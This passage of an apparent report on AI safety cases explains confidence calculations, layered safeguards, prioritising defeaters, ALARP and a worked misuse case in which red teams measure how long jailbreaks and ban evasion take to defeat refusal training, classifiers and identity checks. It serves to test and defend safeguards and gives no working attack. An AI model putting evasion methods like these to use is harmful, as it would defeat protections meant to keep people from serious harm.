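*P*(claim) = *P*(*W*) × *P*(*S*₁) × … × *P*(*S*ₙ)

This product rule assumes that the parts are independent, so that a failure in one makes failure in another no more likely. The sum-of-doubts rule is more cautious. The doubt in a claim is one minus the confidence in it, and the chance that at least one part is false can't exceed the sum of the doubts. This gives a lower bound:

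*P*(claim) ≥ *P*(*W*) + *P*(*S*₁) + … + *P*(*S*ₙ) − *n*

The bound holds even when the parts are related. If it comes out negative, the analyst counts it as zero.

For illustration, Barrett and colleagues assumed confidence of 0.6 in detection, 0.9 in revision and 0.8 in shutdown, given the evidence for each. These multiply to 0.432. Suppose the developer can raise any one of them by 0.1:

- raising detection to 0.7 gives 0.504
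- raising revision to 1.0 gives 0.48
- raising shutdown to 0.9 gives 0.486

Improving detection helps most because it is the weakest step. Adding 0.1 to one step raises the result by 0.1 times the product of the other steps, and that product is largest for the step with the lowest value. The sum-of-doubts rule gives 0.3 for the three steps and 0.4 after any of the improvements, so it measures the total doubt but doesn't show which step to improve first.

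The full calculation has seven parts: the steps themselves, a side-claim about the evidence for each step, and a side-claim that the steps follow one another without delay.

| Part | Confidence given the evidence | Side-claim about the evidence | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Revision within five days | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Shutdown within one day | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
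| No delay between steps | | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Multiplying the last column gives 0.17, which the paper rounds to 0.2. The doubts sum to 1.5, so that rule gives zero. The extra parts also show a weakness that isn't visible in the three steps alone. Shutdown looked fairly solid at 0.8, but its side-claim, that a rehearsal of the emergency procedure represents real conditions, has only 0.7, which makes it the second-weakest of the seven parts.

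Barrett and colleagues then calculated that, to be 95% confident in the seven-day claim, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each of its seven parts under either rule. They doubted that anyone could reach this for claims about future attacks. A whole safety case has far more parts, and with 50 the developer would need about 99.9% confidence in each under the product rule.

### Layered safeguards

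Some safeguards are backups for each other, so harm occurs only if all of them fail. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, which stops 60% of attempts, and adds an output filter, which stops 90%. If the two fail independently, 0.4 × 0.1 = 4% of attempts get through.

The developer now has time to improve one layer by five percentage points. Improving the weaker layer to 65% would reduce what gets through to 3.5%, while improving the stronger one to 95% would reduce it to 2%. The five points remove an eighth of what the weaker layer misses but half of what the stronger one misses. The stronger layer is therefore the better one to improve, which is the opposite of the advice for a chain of necessary claims.

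Comparing gains in percentage points can be misleading, though, because the last few points are usually the hardest to gain. Halving the weaker layer's misses, from 40% to 20%, would also bring the total down to 2%, so it is more useful to compare how easily the developer can halve each layer's misses.

The 4% figure assumes that the layers fail independently. Suppose instead that 2% of attempts exploit a flaw common to both layers, such as a prompt that fools the model and also disguises its answer from the filter. Those attempts all get through, and so do 4% of the remaining 98%. The total is about 5.9%, almost one and a half times the original figure.

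The common flaw also limits what further work can achieve. Improving the filter to 95% now brings the total down to 4.0%, not 2%, and even a perfect filter on ordinary attempts would leave 2%. A third layer that stops half of attempts would bring the total to 4.0% if the flaw defeats it too, and to 3.0% if it doesn't. A developer that already has two decent layers should care more about whether a third works differently from them than about how well it works alone.

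A red team can check whether two layers share flaws by testing both with the same attempts. If the layers failed independently, about 40 of 1,000 attempts would get past both. If 59 do, the layers are sharing failures. Testing each layer separately would not show this, and neither would testing the filter on easy requests that the model would have refused anyway, because the attempts that matter are the ones that get past the model.

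### Choosing the rule that fits the argument

Layers of evidence work much like layers of safeguards. Bloomfield and Rushby devised the product and sum-of-doubts rules but no longer recommend either for general use. Both rules give very low confidence at the top of any large argument and largely ignore why a claim has several sub-claims. Bloomfield and Rushby have replaced them with a set of rules for different situations. The table shows the overall confidence these rules give when the same three sub-claims have confidence of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8.

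| How the sub-claims relate | Rule | Confidence in the claim above |
|---|---|---|
| All must hold, and nobody knows how they are related | Sum of doubts | 0.55 |
| All must hold, and they are independent | Product | 0.61 |
| Each step builds on the one before | Product, with each value taken given the earlier steps (0.89 and 0.95 here) | 0.76 |
| Each covers a separate and equal share of the problem | Average | 0.85 |
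| All cover the same ground | Highest value | 0.90 |
| Each covers the whole problem by independent means | One minus the product of the doubts | 0.997 |

The same three numbers give anything from 0.55 to 0.997, so the choice of rule can matter much more than the accuracy of the inputs. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that assessors who don't know how sub-claims are related should try several rules and see whether the difference matters. Two items of evidence that each give 49% confidence would together give 74% if they were independent, but the true figure could be anywhere from 49% (complete overlap) to 98% (no overlap).

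They also returned to the seven-day example, where the revision and shutdown steps each depend on the success of the steps before them. The confidence figures already account for this, so in their view the product rule gives the exact answer. The confidence is low because the assumed inputs are low.

Their rule for combining diverse evidence can lower confidence when evidence is added. If testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and an automatic analysis of the code gives 90%, the combination gives 99.5%. They then multiply by their confidence that the two methods are independent, say 90%, and get 89.5%. That is lower than the 95% from testing alone, though running a second analysis can hardly have made the program worse. The multiplication gives neither method any credit if they are not independent, when it would be more sensible to fall back on the higher of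 the two figures, 95%.

### Sensitivity analysis on a confidence network

For a large case, software can find the mitigations the argument depends on. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche, 2015) turns a GSN diagram into a network in which every claim and item of evidence has a confidence between 0 and 1. Each link also has a number for how strongly the lower claim would support the upper one if the lower claim were certain. The analyst also marks whether the supports for a claim are complementary, meaning the claim needs all of them, or alternative, meaning each supports it independently.

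In the worked example, tests and a formal verification independently support the claim that a system is fit for use. Confidence in the tests is 0.8 and their link to the claim has a strength of 0.9, so they contribute 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Confidence in the verification and the strength of its link are both 0.7, so it contributes 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Combining the two as alternatives gives 0.72 + 0.49 − 0.72 × 0.49, or about 0.857.

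The analyst then sets each value in turn to 0 and to 1, holding the others fixed. Confidence in the claim ranges from 0.49 to 0.949 as confidence in the tests changes, and from 0.72 to 0.916 as confidence in the verification changes. A tornado graph shows these ranges for every input as a bar chart, with the longest bar at the top.

The two halves of each bar measure different things, much as the nuclear measures do. Losing all confidence in the tests would subtract about 0.37, while perfecting them would add only 0.09. The developer should therefore mainly guard against anything that would undermine the tests, such as a change to the system after testing ended.

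Guiochet and colleagues applied the method to a robot that helps patients walk. The network for its safety case had 65 nodes, and the software drew the tornado graph in a few minutes. All but two of the arguments were complementary, which suggests that real cases may contain few backups. They note that the graph changes one value at a time, so it can't reveal a combination of small failures, and that it doesn't show how hard each value is to improve. The analyst must also supply the values, and the paper leaves open where these should come from.

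### Barrier models in aviation

Aviation engineers often draw a safety architecture alongside the argument. From left to right, this diagram shows the events that could start an accident, the hazard and the consequences, with barriers in between. Each barrier has an integrity, the probability that it works when needed. The barriers are mitigations, so the diagram shows mitigations explicitly, unlike CAE or GSN.

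*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) uses one for an aircraft that steers itself along the ground with a camera and a neural network. The hazard is that the aircraft strays too far from the centre line, and the consequence is that it runs off the side of the runway. One initiating event is that something has hidden the runway markings, in which case a barrier turns off the camera-based steering. The last barrier is emergency braking, after the aircraft has strayed.

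All the numbers are illustrative. In 32 test runs the steering barrier failed 8 times, so its integrity is 24/32, or 0.75. After the aircraft enters service, the operator relaxes the barrier to get more traffic through, and it fails in 4 of the next 10 runs. Adding these to the test results gives 30 successes in 42, or 0.714. The same data raise the estimated chance of hidden markings from 5% to 6.7%. With both updates, the modelled probability of leaving the runway rises from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000, or 1.49 times the approved figure. The official risk category doesn't change, so a team that tracked only the category would miss the increase.

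More of that increase came from the hidden markings than from the barrier. The barrier's failure rate rose by about a seventh, while hidden markings became a third more common. An operator that repaired only the barrier would remove less than half of the increase.

Denney and Pai then suppose that the operator also delays the emergency braking, lowering its integrity to about 0.96. The risk of leaving the runway rises about tenfold, above the approved level. If the barriers' failure probabilities simply multiply, the braking's failure rate must also have risen tenfold, from about 0.4% to 4%. Delaying the braking has such a large effect because it is the last barrier on every pathway and because it was so reliable before. The operator might not notice the change, since even at the higher risk an accident would happen only about once in 4,000 runs.

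An AI developer could draw refusal training, filters, account bans and monitoring in the same way. It could also use data from real use to update its estimates of their integrity, but it would need an uplift model to estimate the expected harm from attempts that get through.

### The case against quantifying confidence

A correct calculation can still reveal little about the real system, partly because it assumes that safeguards are independent, which is false whenever they share staff, data or a supplier. Barrett and colleagues point out that the product and sum-of-doubts rules also give more thorough cases lower scores. If an author adds a claim that everyone had silently assumed, with 98% confidence, the total falls even though the case has become more transparent. An author could therefore raise the score by deleting the claim.

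In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), NASA engineers Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined twelve such techniques. They tried to reproduce each technique's published example, then changed the example to see whether the answer remained believable. They found counterexamples to nine techniques. Two others had no worked example that they could reproduce, and the last had an example that didn't suit the purpose.

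In one counterexample, Graydon and Holloway took an argument covering 21 hazards and replaced the favourable evidence about one hazard with strongly unfavourable evidence. Support for the top claim fell only from 0.80 to 0.77, and the technique would still have accepted the argument, because the good evidence about the other hazards masked the bad evidence. They then relabelled 19 of the well-supported hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence, and support fell to 0.08.

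Another technique gave 89.5% confidence that a system was safe, based partly on 85% confidence that its engineers had found all the hazards. Cutting that 85% to 0.1% lowered the result only to 86.4%, which is implausibly high when the list of hazards is almost certainly incomplete. A sensitivity analysis using this technique would therefore wrongly rank the search for hazards as barely worth the effort.

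Graydon and Holloway found only thin evidence for the techniques, the best of which was an experiment with 31 master's students and a survey of 21 safety experts. They concluded that without strong, direct evidence that such a technique gives trustworthy results, nobody could justify relying on it to decide whether to use a critical system. Many practitioners seem to agree. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 of them, 13 of whom had a negative view of quantifying confidence and one of whom had a positive view.

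Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method avoids these failures because assessors check an argument's logic before they calculate anything, and strongly unfavourable evidence about one hazard would make the argument fail that check. Their method also accounts properly for doubts about the list of hazards. In the 89.5% example, it gives 76.5% when confidence in the list is 85%, and 89.9% when that confidence is 99.9%.

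This answers the particular counterexamples but not the demand for evidence. Assessors still have to judge whether a weak claim is good enough to pass the first check, and no study shows that systems whose safety cases have higher calculated confidence have fewer accidents. Graydon and Holloway propose such a study, though they note that accidents are rare and most safety cases are confidential.

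Choosing the inputs more consistently doesn't solve the problem either. Barrett and colleagues had language models act as a panel of experts and estimate the probabilities, partly so that others could reproduce the figures. But as Graydon and Holloway observe, a technique that always produces a "medium" confidence rating is perfectly repeatable and completely uninformative.

### When a ranking survives bad numbers

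SRI's *Confidence Measures*, a set of slides on Assurance 2.0, recommends using the calculated doubt to track the weak and strong parts of an argument and to compare arguments, but not to make overall decisions. This is a sensible compromise, because inaccurate estimates of doubt can still be in the right order.

If the database agent produces ten times as many record-destroying faults as the company assumed, the risk is about 1 in 67 a year and the top claim is false, but code review is still the mitigation most worth improving. In the seven-day example, the ranking of the three steps depends only on the order of their values. If the true figures were 0.3, 0.7 and 0.5 instead of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8, detection would still come first. Similarly, Denney and Pai use the ratio of current to approved risk because there are good grounds to doubt an absolute probability for a rare event. An error that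 multiplies both figures by the same factor cancels out in the ratio.

Errors that affect only some of the inputs are more dangerous. A developer may have measured one safeguard carefully and guessed at another. If the true confidence in detection were 0.75, the realism of the shutdown rehearsal, at 0.7, would become the weakest part of the seven-day argument. The developer can test for this by repeating the calculation across the plausible range of each value. If two items change places in the ranking, the developer should treat them as tied and choose between them on other grounds.

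Misreading the structure of an argument can reverse the conclusion about which safeguard to improve. Suppose two safeguards work 60% and 90% of the time. If both have to succeed, as when one detects an attack and the other stops it, adding five points to the weaker one raises overall success from 54% to 58.5%, while adding them to the stronger one raises it to only 57%. If they are layers, so that either one is enough, improving the stronger one helps more. A developer that mistakes one structure for the other will work on the wrong safeguard even if it has measured both perfectly.

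A ranking leaves out any pathway or common flaw that nobody has listed. To decide whether to release the system, the developer also needs to know whether the risk is below the limit, which requires absolute numbers that are roughly right, not just a ranking.

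## Deciding which weakness to work on first

Once a developer has identified the parts of its safety case that the conclusion depends on, it will often find that several are weak, and it can rarely fix them all at once. It has to decide how to respond to each weakness, and then in what order to do the work.

### Four responses to a weak point

The database company's case is weak where it relies on code review. Reviewers missed 1.5% of the planted faults, but their true miss rate could be as high as 4%, and the top claim fails if it is above 2%. The table shows the company's options and the yearly risk if the true miss rate is 4%. The top claim's limit on yearly risk is 0.002.

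| Response | In the example | Yearly risk at a 4% miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.004 |
| Strengthen the mitigation | Training that halves the reviewers' misses | 0.002 |
| Add an independent mitigation | A scanner that catches 60% of the faults reviewers miss | 0.0016 |
| Gather better evidence | A larger trial with planted faults | 0.004 |
| Narrow the deployment | 400 changes a year instead of 1,000 | 0.0016 |

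Strengthening a mitigation makes most sense when the company knows why it fails. If all three missed faults were in long changes that reviewers had skimmed, the company can ban long changes. If nobody can explain the misses, a second safeguard that works differently, such as the scanner, is the better choice, because it doesn't depend on knowing why the first one fails. The company does have to test the scanner on faults that reviewers miss, since catching faults they already find adds nothing.

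Narrowing the deployment is often the quickest response and the easiest to reverse, but the company loses the work that the agent would have done. If the company instead rewrote the top claim to allow a risk of 1 in 200, the case would hold, but the customers' records would be no safer. Rewriting the claim is reasonable when the original was stronger than anyone needed. Barrett and colleagues contrast the claim that an AI system poses no cyber risk with the claim that harm above a stated size has at most a stated probability. A developer can be more confident in the weaker claim, and it may be enough for the decision.

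Better evidence does not reduce the risk itself. To rule out a miss rate above 2% with 95% confidence, the company would have to plant more than 2,000 faults in a trial and see only about 1.5% missed. The trial is worth running if a good result would save the company from buying an expensive safeguard. If the company would install the scanner whatever the result, it should do so without running the trial.

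Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, list similar responses and add monitoring, for doubts that nobody can settle in advance.

### What happens to a doubt

Defeaters, the doubts that could undermine a case, come in three types according to *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024). A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, an undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, and an undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence could be sound and the claim still false. Suppose the database company has one of each:

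- **Rebutting:** the agent may be able to delete live records by running a maintenance script.
- **Undermining:** the audit may have examined an out-of-date version of the agent's account.
- **Undercutting:** the reviewers knew about the trial, so they may have been more careful than they are in everyday work.

*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes how developers can deal with a defeater. While the defeater is open, the claim it targets is unsupported, and so is the top claim. If an investigation refutes the defeater, the claim regains its support, and the developer can keep the record for later reviewers with the same doubt. If the investigation confirms the defeater, the developer has to change the argument and perhaps the system. The database company might remove the agent's access to the script, or add a monitor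 that blocks deletions while the agent is running. The developer may instead accept the flaw as a residual risk, but only if it is insignificant.

The developer therefore has to answer every defeater before the case is complete, but the order affects how soon it learns that it has to change something. Barrett and colleagues add that if the system is already in use, finding a real problem sooner reduces how long people are exposed to it.

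### Quick checks and slow checks

Suppose one small team has to check all three of the company's doubts, and that they are independent of each other.

| Doubt | Chance that it is right | Weeks to check | Chance per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can delete records with a script | 50% | 2 | 25% |
| The audit examined the wrong version | 20% | 1 | 20% |
| Reviewers are less careful outside the trial | 60% | 12 | 5% |

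The third check is slow because the company has to hide planted faults among real changes for three months. If the team starts with the most likely doubt, it needs an average of 12 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 1 = 13 weeks to find the first real problem or clear all three doubts. If it starts with the check that has the highest chance of finding a problem per week of work, and continues in that order, it needs 2 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 12 = 7.3 weeks.

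Ordering the checks by chance per week, highest first, gives the shortest average time for any such list. If one check has chance *p* and length *s*, and the next has chance *q* and length *t*, doing them in that order takes *s* + (1 − *p*)*t* on average, and the reverse order takes *t* + (1 − *q*)*s*. The first order is shorter exactly when *p*/*s* is greater than *q*/*t*.

The average is 7.3 weeks, but the team has a 60% chance of finding a problem within three weeks, and otherwise it works for fifteen. If the company can spare a second and a third team and start all the checks at once, the average falls to 5.8 weeks.

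The company could also skip the check and fix the supposed problem straight away. If the check takes *t* weeks, the fix takes *f* weeks, and the check has probability *p* of showing that the fix is needed, then checking first takes an average of *t* + *pf* weeks. Fixing at once is quicker if *f* is less than *t* / (1 − *p*). For the doubt about reviewers, this threshold is 12 / 0.4 = 30 weeks. Installing a scanner in ten weeks is therefore a better use of time than a 12-week check, and it lowers the risk even if the reviewers turn out to be as careful as ever. For the doubt about the audit, the threshold is 1.25 weeks, so the company should check before it rebuilds anything. The comparison assumes that the fix works and has no serious side effects.

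### A scoring method

Ordering checks by chance per week leaves out how much each doubt matters. The method in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* takes this into account in three steps:

1. The developer first deals with defeaters that threaten the logic of the argument, for example by attacking a reasoning step.
2. It then takes those that would force the widest changes to the system or the argument, because a big change can invalidate checks that the team has already finished. For the same reason, defeaters near the top of the argument usually come before those lower down.
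3. It scores the rest and works down from the highest score.

The score combines the probability that the defeater will be sustained, the impact (the rise in confidence in the top claim if it is refuted) and the effort of resolving it, each between 0 and 1:

score = (*w*ₚ × probability + *w*ᵢ × impact) / (*w*ₑ × effort)

Each team sets its own weights *w*. A team can also change the order when circumstances call for it, for example if an expert or a testing facility is available for only a few weeks.

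Barrett and colleagues tried the method on two doubts about their seven-day claim. The numbers are hypothetical, and all the weights are 1.

| | Slow detection | Reluctance to shut down |
|---|---|---|
| The doubt | Earlier new attacks, made without AI, went unnoticed for weeks | Decision-makers under pressure have ignored shutdown procedures |
| What it attacks | Evidence | A side-claim |
| Probability | 0.75 | 0.65 |
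| Impact | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Effort | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Score | 1.38 | 0.85 |
| Possible fix | Make the AI less able to devise new attacks | Give an independent authority oversight of shutdown decisions |

Detection ranks first, which seems right because it is more likely to be a real problem, matters more and takes less effort to settle. Almost any sensible formula would also rank it first, so the example is a weak test of this formula.

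Impact hardly affects the formula's scores, because the impacts in the example are about a tenth the size of the probabilities. Without them the scores would be 1.25 and 0.81. A doubt with a probability of 0.9, an effort of 0.5 and no effect on the top claim would score 1.8 and be worked on first. Multiplying probability by impact instead of adding them would prevent that. The formula has weights because a team short of staff might care more about effort, but the effort weight divides every score by the same number, so it can't change the order.

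Barrett and colleagues point out the imbalance between probability and impact, and recommend testing how the ranking changes with the weights. They also say that the inputs are subjective and that the method assumes that defeaters are independent. In practice, one defeater may make another more likely, a single test may settle two, or fixing one may make another irrelevant. They leave such cases for later work.

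Another difficulty is that most of the probabilities are close together. The panel of language models that Barrett and colleagues used gave seven of the eight defeaters in the hacking template probabilities between 62% and 73%, and repeated runs varied by 4 to 7 points. The order of those seven would therefore depend mostly on effort. The impact figure also assumes that refuting a defeater raises confidence above its starting level. Barrett and colleagues treat this as an open question, since refuting a doubt may only restore the confidence that the developer had before anyone raised it.

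The first two steps are probably more useful than the score, because they need no numbers and stop a team from improving the evidence for a branch of the argument that the team may have to remove.

### As low as reasonably practicable

A developer that has ranked its weaknesses still needs a rule for when it may stop reducing risk. British safety law has such a rule, which requires the operator to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The Court of Appeal set out the test in 1949, in *Edwards v National Coal Board*. The employer weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave a measure out only by showing that the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, therefore presumes that the employer will adopt the measure. In the examples in its staff guidance,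 *ALARP "at a glance"*, spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, and spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously proportionate.

ALARP can require an operator to pay for a measure that costs several times its benefit, whereas an ordinary cost-benefit test requires the benefit to at least equal the cost. HSE has no formula for the multiple, but its guidance on cost-benefit analysis reports rules of thumb from its nuclear inspectors: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. The guidance also says that a cost-benefit analysis can't be the only argument.

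Suppose a permanent loss of records would cost the database company's customers £2 million. With a miss rate of 1.5%, the scanner would lower the yearly risk from 0.0015 to 0.0006, which is worth £1,800 a year. With a factor of 10, the company should buy it at any price up to £18,000 a year. With a miss rate of 4%, that limit would be £48,000. The company doesn't know the miss rate, but it would have to buy a scanner that costs £10,000 a year in either case.

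The same calculation fails for a catastrophe. Suppose the catastrophe would cause £10 billion of harm and a safeguard would halve its probability. If that probability is 1 in 1,000 a year, the safeguard is worth £5 million a year, and with the factor of 10 the developer should pay up to £50 million. If it is 1 in a million, the developer should pay at most £50,000. As *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes, estimates for rare or novel catastrophes involve debatable assumptions or great uncertainty, so a developer could defend either probability. HSE advises employers to vary uncertain inputs and check whether the conclusion changes, which it would here.

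*Clear, Compelling Arguments* raises a further problem. If a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity "would appear to be infinite". ALARP would then require every possible measure, including never releasing the model, because no finite cost is disproportionate to an infinite harm. Feakins and colleagues think that ALARP eases this difficulty, but it can do so only after somebody has put a finite value on the catastrophe.

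Unforeseen harms are harder still to prioritise. A developer has to assess a residual risk before accepting it, and Barrett and colleagues note that this assessment may be impossible for new kinds of attack. They suggest putting more weight on resilience, and arguing that it will be sufficient even for unexpected events.

HSE inspectors usually avoid such calculations by comparing an employer's measures with recognised good practice. For new technology, HSE expects the employer to follow whatever good practice exists and then consider what more it can do. Frontier AI has little settled practice, and HSE doesn't treat a measure as the standard merely because a few firms have adopted it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that AI organisations mostly set their limits by capability thresholds or by the added risk over a baseline, rather than by principles like ALARP.

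An AI developer can still apply the presumption in favour of the measure without knowing the probability. The developer lists the mitigations it has rejected, with a reason for each, and adopts any cheap measure that nobody can give a reason against. Cost should not count as a reason to reject a measure when the plausible range of risk extends above the level the developer has called unacceptable, because ALARP covers only risks below that level.

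The test of gross disproportion is in dispute. *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (Nail, 2025) quotes a 2011 judgment in which Britain's highest court called the test an "unjustified gloss" on the law. In November 2025, a government taskforce on nuclear regulation proposed replacing it with a test of what is proportionate, in wording close to a proposal from Nail's law firm. The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) promised a legal definition of "grossly disproportionate" for the nuclear industry by the end of 2026. In late September, *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported that some clarifications of how the industry should define risk were more than 90 days late.

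### Owners and dates

Engineers keep a hazard log, a running list of the hazards they have to mitigate. Feakins and colleagues note that a tracking system can link to the log and assign actions for each unacceptable hazard, which turns a ranking into a plan of work. The database company's log might contain these entries.

| Weakness | Action | Owner | Due | Closed when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can reach the backup folder | Move the backups to separate storage | Head of security | 8 January | Engineers restore all records after a simulated deletion |
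| A script may delete live records | Check every script the agent can run | Head of databases | 15 January | The agent fails to delete test records with any script |
| Reviewers may be less careful than in the trial | Install the scanner | Head of engineering | 15 March | The scanner catches 60% of planted faults that reviewers missed |

The last column prevents an owner from closing an entry before finding out whether the action worked. The owner of an action need not be the risk owner. An engineer can be responsible for installing a scanner without having the authority to decide that customers should accept the risk from what it misses.

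Doubts about the argument, known as defeaters, need similar records. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends documenting the search for them as an essential part of the case, just as engineers document hazards. Gohar and colleagues propose a card for each defeater, with its target, source, severity, trigger, mitigation, residual risk and current status. In one of their examples, a drone has to detect nearby aircraft, and its safety argument assumed that combining several sensors made detection more reliable. When the sensors were badly calibrated, combining them amplified their errors, and the drone switched back and forth between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it. This happened in 15 of 100 test missions. The mitigation keeps the camera from pointing too near the sun, but it isn't available on all aircraft, so the card also records a remaining risk that the drone will fail to detect something.

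### Ways to misuse a ranking

Any score that divides by effort favours easy work. After three weeks, the database company may have cleared two of its three doubts, but the chance that its case is free of all three problems will have risen only from 16% to 40%, because the most likely problem has not been ruled out. The company may still feel nearly finished, and if the release date is close, it will be tempted to leave the 12-week check for later. It can guard against this by starting that check on the first day, or by installing the scanner without waiting for the result.

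Gohar and colleagues describe a deliberate version of the problem, "defeater hacking", in which a team leaves out, misclassifies or selects defeaters to make the case look stronger than it is. A long list of trivial doubts, all refuted, can look like rigour. They also found that several defeaters in the literature were too general to be useful, amounting to "Unless it doesn't work." Nobody can estimate how likely such a doubt is to be true or how much effort it would take to address, so it can't be ranked until someone makes it specific. Outsiders are more likely to find the doubts that matter in a safety case than the team that wrote it.

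Another mistake is to improve the document and leave the system alone. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for cases that rubber-stamp a conclusion, and the UK government complains that nuclear safety cases have become excessively detailed tools for showing compliance. A developer can check its log by asking, for each closed entry, whether anything has changed in the system, in how people use it, or in what the developer knows about it. A new test result counts because it adds to what the developer knows, even if the system stays the same, but rewording a claim doesn't count.

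The easiest way to close an entry is to label it a residual risk. The label is legitimate if the risk is insignificant, but small risks add up. Ten risks of 0.0002 a year would use up the database company's whole limit.

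## A worked example with safeguards against misuse

Unlike the database example, a misuse case involves people who are trying to defeat the safeguards and will look for the weakest one. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through such a case for an imaginary developer, from the top claim to a numerical estimate of the risk. Joshua Clymer also led the 2024 framework with the four types of argument.

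Developers already test their safeguards with red teams, but a result such as "skilled testers needed 50 hours" isn't enough to decide whether to release the model. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* is meant to let developers set thresholds on such measurements and base decisions on them.

### The claim and the safeguards

The developer's tests show that its assistant, without safeguards, could help people cause large-scale harm by a particular pathway, so the developer cannot make an inability argument. It instead argues that, with safeguards, the assistant does not increase expected harm by more than a set threshold. Safety frameworks usually describe risk in levels such as "high", so the developer first has to put numbers on these levels. It then tries to bring the assistant's risk with safeguards down to about that of a weaker model that needs none.

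The case concerns novices, people with little or no experience in the field and less than $30,000 to spend. An "attempt" means that a novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause the harm. The developer has six safeguards:

- refusal training
- classifiers that check each request and answer, block the harmful ones and log them
- identity checks, which make it hard to open a new account after a ban
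- suspensions and bans, with reports to the authorities in the worst cases
- a bounty for people who report jailbreaks
- daily patching, in which the developer trains the assistant and the classifiers on newly found jailbreaks

The bounty and the patching don't stop the first person who uses a jailbreak, but they shorten the time it works. The developer also buys jailbreaks on black markets if the price falls to what a novice might pay. Real bounties have become more convincing by that standard. In February 2026, Anthropic was offering up to $45,000 for a universal jailbreak (one that works on almost any request), up from $26,000 the previous May. The new figure is more than the paper's novice could spend, although a seller might still find several buyers.

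### Measuring how long evasion takes

Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the steps of the pathway. They keep it from the team that builds the safeguards so that the team doesn't tune the safeguards to those requests. A red team then tries to get useful answers out of the assistant. A grader scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the unguarded assistant's answer. Each tester's results form a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent. The developer combines these curves and extends them beyond the end of the test.

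The testers have to try hard, or the safeguards will look better than they are. Clymer and colleagues suggest paying contractors a bonus for getting past the safeguards, replacing those who do much worse than the rest, and not hiring anyone who owns shares in the company. Testers may start with the easiest requests and use anything a novice could obtain, including jailbreaks sold online.

Account bans need a separate test. If the developer banned its testers, they would spend much of their time opening accounts instead of looking for weaknesses. So the developer tells testers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty to their score. A second red team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and experts adjust that time to account for illegal methods the team can't try.

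Suppose a tester works for 40 hours and would have been banned five times, and a new account takes 20 hours to obtain. The total is 140 hours, of which 100 are spent replacing banned accounts. If the developer relaxed its identity checks so that a new account took two hours, the total would fall to 50. Most of the delay therefore depends on the identity checks, even though they never block a harmful answer. The main test can't separate the effects of refusal training and the classifiers, because testers face both at once. To find out how much each adds, the developer would have to repeat the test with one switched off.

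Patching is also awkward to test, because a tester who finds a universal jailbreak could fulfil the whole set of requests in an afternoon, before any daily patch. A real novice could use only a few answers a day, and the jailbreak might be patched by the next day. In the paper's test, the developer therefore patches after every three fulfilled requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first.

### Turning time into risk

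The "uplift model" converts the measured delay into expected harm. In slightly simplified notation, with 0 for no assistant, 1 for the unguarded assistant and 2 for the guarded one, the formulas are:

*U* = *R*₂ − *R*₀

*R*₀ = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*₀(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

*R*₂ = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*₂(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

*p*₂(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*₁(*r*/*Q*)

| Symbol | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| *U* | Uplift, the extra expected harm per year | Result |
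| *R*₀, *R*₂ | Expected harm per year without the assistant, and with the guarded one | Result |
| *a* | Expected number of attempts per year | Experts on the threat |
| *D* | Expected damage from each successful attempt | Experts on the threat |
| *t*, *f*(*t*) | Time spent on an attempt, and how attempts are distributed over that time | Experts on the threat |
| *p*₀(*t*) | Chance that an attempt of length *t* succeeds without the assistant | Experts on the threat |
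| *p*₁(*t*) | The same chance with the unguarded assistant | Experts, using capability tests |
| *p*₂(*t*) | The same chance with the guarded assistant | Fourth formula |
| *r* | Number of harmful requests the assistant has fulfilled | Varies |
| *Q* | Requests a novice makes per unit of time with the unguarded assistant | Experts, using capability tests |
| *E*(*r*) | Time needed to evade the safeguards for *r* requests | Red-team tests |

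The integrals average the chance of success over attempts of every length. The fourth formula uses the red-team result. A novice who would need *r*/*Q* months to make *r* requests of an unguarded assistant needs *E*(*r*) months more when it is guarded, and has the same chance of success.

The paper prints the formula for *R*₀ with *p*₁ where its definitions call for *p*₀, which must be a slip. With *p*₁, *R*₀ would be the risk from an unguarded assistant, so any safeguard that caused a delay would make the uplift negative, wrongly implying that releasing the assistant had reduced risk.

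### The calculation with numbers

Suppose there are ten attempts a year. These are invented figures for how long they last and how often they succeed.

| Length of attempt | Share of attempts | Success without the assistant | Success with the unguarded assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 60% | 0.1% | 2% |
| Three months | 30% | 0.5% | 6% |
| Six months | 10% | 2% | 12% |

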